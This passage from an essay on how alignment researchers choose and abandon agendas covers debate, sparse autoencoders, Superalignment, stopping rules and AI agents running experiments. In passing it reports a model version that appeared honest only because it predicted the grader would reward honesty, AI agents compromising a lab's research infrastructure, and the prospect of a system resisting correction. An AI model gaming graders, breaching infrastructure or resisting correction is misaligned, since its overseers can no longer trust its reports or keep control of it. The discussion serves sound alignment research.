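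| Khan and colleagues (2024) | AI models | People | No help | 60% | 88% |

Earlier tests by Parrish and colleagues (2022), with only one or two rounds of argument, found no benefit for human judges. The later gains are large, but much of the improvement over judges who had no help probably came from hiding the story from them. The debaters could quote from a text the judge had never seen, which helps whether or not debate favours the truth. People overseeing a superintelligence might have all the relevant information and still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, compared the two situations using AI judges. Debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked information, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

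Theorists have made some progress on the hidden errors. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a version of debate in which honesty can win even if nobody can find the flaw in a dishonest argument, but only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in how likely each step seems. In June 2026 Irving still said that there was no good solution. He also said that current models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy collapses, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments with these models therefore don't show what much stronger models would do.

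A model might also never learn to be honest, even if honesty is the best strategy. Resolution says that debate would be useless if practical training couldn't reach the safe outcome that the theory describes. Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, has spent eight years on debate and now describes its main weaknesses more clearly than most critics do. He seems to have kept working on it without becoming certain that it will succeed, and Resolution lists it among several bets "all of which could fail".

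### What the record leaves out

These agendas differ a lot in what they told outsiders beforehand and afterwards.

| Agenda | Test stated in advance | Who decided | Published account of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 programme | None made public | MIRI's leaders | Brief reasons, without the technical details |
| Agent Foundations | Yearly progress scores, for some years | MIRI's leaders, later Resolution | Brief reasons for ending it at MIRI |
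| Sparse autoencoders | None agreed at first | Each laboratory for itself | Detailed results from DeepMind |
| Superalignment | Four-year deadline | OpenAI | Leike's criticisms and press reports |
| Debate | Honest debaters should beat liars | Mainly its inventors and their colleagues | Several papers on its main weakness |

DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders is the closest thing here to a post-mortem, and it covers a change of priorities at one laboratory. The evidence for the other cases comes from short announcements and participants' later accounts. This is understandable, since MIRI feared helping people build dangerous AI, Superalignment's leaders had left, and researchers who have given up on a project usually want to start the next one. But the lack of detail makes it hard for others to learn whether an idea failed, was carried out badly or lost its funding.

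We can't estimate a success rate for alignment agendas from these cases because they all come from prominent organisations. They also involve some of the same people. Irving and Christiano worked on both RLHF and debate, and Irving now leads the organisation that houses Agent Foundations. Most importantly, none of these agendas has been tested on the systems it was meant for, which are AI systems more capable than people, so even a good result on today's models could be misleading.

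The cases are more informative about how people stop pursuing an agenda. The DeepMind team could compare its method with a simple alternative within months, and it changed course when the alternative did better. Barnes's experiments exposed debate's main weakness within about two years of the original proposal. MIRI's leaders had no such test for the 2017 programme and had to judge for themselves whether it was progressing fast enough.

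## Which lessons carry over to choosing alignment research

Neural networks and scaling succeeded in ordinary machine learning, and RLHF's clearest success was commercial. Lessons from these bets carry over to alignment research only as far as it resembles that earlier work. The two differ in at least five ways that affect how long someone should stick with an unpopular idea.

### Five differences

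Success is much easier to see in machine learning than in alignment research. AlexNet's score in the ImageNet competition was enough to convince two of Geoffrey Hinton's most vigorous opponents. But a model trained with an alignment method could pass every test without its developers knowing why. For example, the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied could look very honest just because it predicted that the grader would reward honesty.

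Feedback can be fast in both fields, but alignment researchers often get it on a slightly different question from the one they care about. Backers of scaling had results from small models within weeks, and those results bore directly on their question. DeepMind's team could compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes within months, but only on current models, while the main worry is about far more capable ones.

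Neural networks also improved as computers got faster, even when their backers did nothing, so the backers had good reason to wait. In alignment, growing computing power can help or hurt. Researchers will be able to test debate properly once models can argue for longer, but those models will also be harder to supervise. More computation can even make a small flaw worse. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised harder against an imperfect reward model, people liked the summaries less. Anyone who says their alignment agenda is only waiting for better computers should explain why the problem won't grow just as fast.

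Machine learning researchers could wait forty years for Hinton to be proved right, but an alignment method has to be ready before developers build the systems it is meant for, and that may be soon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for an automated AI researcher. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares guessed that theoretical work like that of some MIRI-supported researchers would take a century at the pace of the previous decade. If both are roughly right, alignment theorists don't have the forty years that Hinton had. But OpenAI may miss its target, and AI may speed up the theoretical work.

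A false success usually does less harm in machine learning than in alignment. Kaplan and colleagues' advice led developers to waste a lot of computation on oversized models for two years, until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it. Developers can recover from some safety failures too. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. But if developers wrongly believed they had aligned a system that could resist correction, they might not be able to fix the mistake. Trusting a bad idea may therefore be worse than overlooking a good one in alignment, though the reverse is probably true in most of machine learning.

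### Whether to start with experiments or theory

Researchers disagree about what to do when they can't test the question they care about most. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso advises them to avoid directions that require a lot of mathematics and seem promising but haven't produced impressive results. He spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning, which tries to track how uncertain a model should be, and then understood why it would never work. He felt that experienced people in the field must have known this and hadn't told him. He is also suspicious of results that hold only for infinitely large systems, and recommends building on technology that already works, such as deep learning.

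Garriga-Alonso describes his own failure, the kind of case that usually goes unreported. But he chose most of his other examples because he already thought they had disappointed. He admits one partial exception, a theory of infinitely wide networks called the neural tangent kernel. It led to µP, a way of setting up networks so that choices tuned on a small one also suit a large one. He calls the neural tangent kernel the most successful theory of deep learning, which may be true. A fairer test would list every mathematical theory of learning that researchers were pursuing in, say, 2010 and count how many proved useful.

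His rule is also harder to apply than it sounds. In a footnote, Garriga-Alonso explains that he chose Bayesian methods because of PILCO, then the only successful reinforcement learning algorithm that learned a model of its environment. PILCO succeeded because it tracked its own uncertainty. It was an impressive result to build on, but it turned out to be more or less a one-off. Similarly, a student who followed the advice to build on what works in 1998 would have chosen support vector machines.

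*Against Deep Ideas* makes a related argument that if two projects are equally promising, the one that sounds profound will attract more attention. Suppose researchers hear about only the best 10% of dull projects but the best 30% of profound ones. The average dull project they hear about is then at the 95th percentile of its kind, and the average profound one is at the 85th. If the two kinds are equally good overall, researchers should prefer the dull project. These percentages are invented, and dull projects may have advantages of their own, such as being easier to publish.

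*Against Deep Ideas* calls two alignment agendas overrated: Natural Abstractions, which looks for concepts that very different minds would all find useful, and Heuristic Arguments, which tries to make informal reasoning about algorithms precise. Researchers have put a lot of thought into both without a clear success, but two unresolved bets chosen by a critic are weak evidence about profound ideas in general. The post also concedes that alignment may require a profound idea. Any particular one would still be very unlikely to work, so researchers should explore many rather than concentrate on a favourite.

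Soares worries about the opposite mistake. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, but its alignment won't. He calls this the sharp left turn, and thinks that most alignment research avoids the problem. One of his examples is work by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman on image classifiers that notice when an image is ambiguous, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and ask a person to label it. Soares is glad that people are trying this but doubts that we can learn much from it about controlling a system after the turn. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the two problems to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator, and feared "a false sense of progress" if people called both alignment.

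Soares relies on selected examples too. His main example is human evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who invented birth control. This shows that such a divergence can happen, but it is only one case, and natural selection differs from training a network in many ways. He also wrote most of the dialogues with other researchers himself, and says he has probably misunderstood some of their plans.

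Soares's view is also hard to test. He doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn arrives, so good results on current models would hardly change his mind. He may be right, but then his critics can't learn much from experiments either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues, more optimistically, that aligning superhuman systems is a machine learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models advance. The experiments on o3 partly support this, since they revealed a worrying kind of failure early enough to study, but they can't show that every serious failure will appear early.

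Soares and *Against Deep Ideas* also seem to disagree about where the effort goes. Soares thinks most person-hours go into work that misses the central problem, while *Against Deep Ideas* argues that profound theories get too many resources. Both could be partly right if people discuss theory much more than they work on it. A count of researchers could settle this, but neither gives one.

The research methodology Paul Christiano described in 2021 gives theorists a faster feedback loop. He proposes an algorithm, then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a badly misaligned system. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm and tries again. One proposal was to train a second network to report what the first has learned. But the second network might instead learn to report what a person would believe, because the two answers are the same whenever people can check. Researchers could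 find this problem by reasoning, without a superhuman system to test.

This approach depends less on famous cases than the others, but the failure stories are also a selected sample, since they are the ones that occurred to Christiano and his colleagues. An algorithm could survive for years because nobody had thought of the right objection. The method could also rule out algorithms that would work well in practice, because the stories only have to be plausible. Researchers don't always agree on which stories count. Soares objected to the same proposal because the first network's concepts might become unreadable just as its abilities started to improve rapidly, and Christiano found the discussion too vague to help him understand why the problem was hard.

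Garriga-Alonso's advice seems right for claims that can be tested on current models, and most researchers probably underuse such tests. The advice can't be a complete rule for alignment, because it would exclude any problem that appears only in stronger systems. An experimenter can partly answer Soares by writing down which claim about stronger systems the experiment bears on, and which result would make that claim less likely.

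### What cases can still teach

Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick*, written in late 2025, defends learning from unrepresentative cases. It draws on Cognitive Flexibility Theory, which Rand Spiro and colleagues introduced in 1988. Spiro found that most doctors couldn't reliably reason from symptoms to the mechanism of a disease, because patients vary so much. Experts instead compared a new patient with fragments of many earlier cases. A doctor who reads about an unusual heart attack learns that it can happen, which is useful even if the doctor doesn't know how often it does.

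Commoncog recommends reading business history in the same way. Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in 2025 without a launch video, and it did extremely well. This shows that a product can succeed without a launch video, but not that launch videos are useless.

Unrepresentative cases can still support modest conclusions, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Neural networks succeeded after most experts had rejected them for decades, so long rejection doesn't prove that an idea is dead. Cyc shows that a talented person can work on one idea for a very long time without succeeding. Cases can also suggest things to check. Universe and OpenAI's robotics project both lacked a model with broad prior knowledge, so someone planning a similar project could ask what prior knowledge their system would need before it could earn its first reward.

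Commoncog is less convincing when it gives little weight to how often each outcome happens. Doctors see ordinary patients every day, so reading about rare cases fills a gap in their experience. But a researcher who chooses a direction every five or ten years hears about rare triumphs all the time and seldom sees an ordinary failure. Commoncog also points out that Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and other famous investors read a lot of business history, but investors who lost their money may have read just as much.

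For people who want a general explanation, Commoncog suggests looking for cases that would disprove it. For example, someone who thinks conviction leads to success would look for people who were sure and failed, and for people who succeeded without being sure. Fei-Fei Li and Jensen Huang are partial examples of the second kind, since they helped neural networks succeed without planning to.

### Ways to test one's own taste

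The most direct test is to write down forecasts with probabilities and check them later, though it takes quite a few to learn anything. If someone says 70% each time but is right only half the time, 20 forecasts would give about 10 correct answers instead of 14, which could easily be bad luck. With 50 forecasts, the gap would be 25 instead of 35, which is hard to explain by chance. A researcher could collect 50 forecasts in a year by predicting the results of individual experiments, or of other people's papers before reading the results. Good calibration on experiments doesn't guarantee good judgement about ten-year bets, but someone who is badly overconfident about next week's results should probably be more worried about their ten-year bets.

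Forecasts are more useful with a stopping condition. Suppose a researcher plans to spend two years on a new way to find hidden goals in language models, and writes this down on the first day:

- **Success:** by month 24, the method finds the hidden goal in at least 15 of 20 models that another team has trained, and does better than the best simple alternative. The researcher gives this a 25% chance.
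- **Value:** success would be worth as much as 150 months of the researcher's ordinary work.
- **Early test:** at month 6, the method should find the goal in at least three of five small models. It has an 80% chance of passing if the project is going to succeed and a 30% chance if it isn't. These figures allow for one rerun if a colleague finds a bug.
- **Stopping rule:** the researcher stops if the method fails the early test.
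- **Restarting:** the researcher will reconsider if someone releases much more accurate tools for reading a model's internal features.

The project is worth starting, since its expected value is 0.25 × 150 = 37.5 months of ordinary work and it takes 24. If the method fails the early test, the chance of success becomes

0.25 × 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.7) = 8.7%

The expected value is now 13 months of work, but finishing would take another 18, so the researcher should stop. If the method passes, the chance of success rises to 47% and the researcher should clearly continue. Planning to stop after a failure raises the expected net gain from 13.5 months to about 16.4. But the rule also ends one in five of the projects that would have succeeded.

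A researcher who started out 90% confident of success would still be 72% confident after the failed test and would want to go on. So it helps to write the rule in terms of the test result rather than the researcher's confidence at the time, and to give a copy to someone who can object. Doug Lenat and his colleagues wrote down what should make them rethink Cyc, but left the decision to themselves.

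The 150-month figure depends on the hardest judgement, which is how likely the method is to work on much more capable systems. Perhaps the researcher thinks the method would be worth 500 months if it did, and gives that a 30% chance. Someone persuaded by Soares might say 10%, which would reduce the value of success to 50 months and make the project not worth starting. No result in the two-year plan would settle which of them was right. A written forecast at least shows that they disagree about this probability rather than about the experiment.

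A strict stopping rule would have ended Hinton's work on neural networks in the 1970s, when he kept giving himself another six months. This is a real objection to such rules, though the case is well known because it ended well. The condition for restarting partly answers the objection. Someone who had stopped in 1975 and written "try again when computers are a thousand times faster" could have returned to the idea later, and might have noticed sooner that computing power was the main problem.

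Published failures would help other people more than the researcher who publishes them. An honest account of why Bayesian methods had disappointed might have saved Garriga-Alonso years. If alignment organisations also listed every project when it began, they could eventually estimate a base rate. With 100 projects and ten successes, the standard error would be

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

so the true rate would probably lie between about 4% and 16%. This would be rough but much better than what anyone has now. The field would still have to agree on what counts as success, and some groups would withhold results they considered dangerous.

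Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* suggests several habits that take less time. Every year or two, researchers could spend a week or two listing the other directions they find most promising, then ask what they would choose if they were starting from scratch. This should make them less likely to stick with an idea just because they have already worked on it, though people who have spent years on an idea will also tend to rate it highly. Olah also advises researchers to write the strongest case for a rival school's taste and to ask how their own community has been wrong over the last few years. Preetum Nakkiran, quoted in the same post, writes a few pages about a project, including what he expects to find, before committing more than a month to it.

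Another suggestion, which directly addresses Soares's complaint, is Boaz Barak's advice to look for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if solving it wouldn't sound impressive. Little evidence supports any of these habits beyond the experience of Olah and others. There is also reason to doubt mentors' ratings of ideas, since Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that reviewers' opinions of a bare idea were a poor predictor of how the project would turn out.

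Spreading effort across agendas protects the field against any one person's bad taste. Soares says he would start to think the odds were good if 200 people were pursuing a hundred "pretty-uncorrelated agendas", even if he doubted each one. If each had a 2% chance and they were independent, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

Now suppose all hundred agendas depend on an assumption that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of working if the assumption is true. Each still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%. A funder should therefore ask what the agendas have in common before counting them. The field would also have to recognise the agenda that worked. If two out of a hundred succeed and ten others look successful but aren't, developers could easily choose the wrong one.

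### If AI agents run the experiments

Researchers need conviction partly to keep going during the months it takes to test an idea. AI agents are reducing the work many tests require. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an increase from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It notes that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the improvement. The results were also uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

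If attempts take little effort, that could weaken the argument that a researcher needs a top-down belief to keep going through bugs. Suppose an idea is correct but an agent has only a 35% chance of implementing it well enough to show this. One failure is then weak evidence against the idea, but ten independent attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time (0.65^10 = 0.013), so ten failures would give the researcher good reason to doubt it. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so ten of their attempts may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones.

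Agents are less help with deciding what to test. In September 2026, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. For now these seem to include research taste. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgement in November. They said that people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for Astra's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

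Tests outside OpenAI support this. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work, including planning research projects, and grades them by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average of 65% for the two leading models in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the employee standard. Models have to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do, so the tasks are probably closer to real research than most benchmarks. But the tasks also include work such as graphic design, so the results are only weak evidence about research taste. Models are also improving quickly, so these results may not hold for long.

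So for many ideas in machine learning, a researcher may soon need curiosity and a budget more than years of conviction. A cheap experiment would not have helped Hinton much in 1975, because the computer he needed didn't exist. Alignment researchers who study systems more capable than any current model have a similar problem. Agents might also worsen the problem Soares worries about, since researchers who can run a hundred experiments on today's models each week may have less patience for questions that no experiment can answer.

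Agents could also speed up theory. In October 2026 OpenAI released many mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. This is encouraging for theorists, because work that would have taken a century might now take far less time, and mathematicians can find errors quickly when a proof is written out. But a correct proof about an idealised agent would not show that its definitions describe the AI systems companies build.
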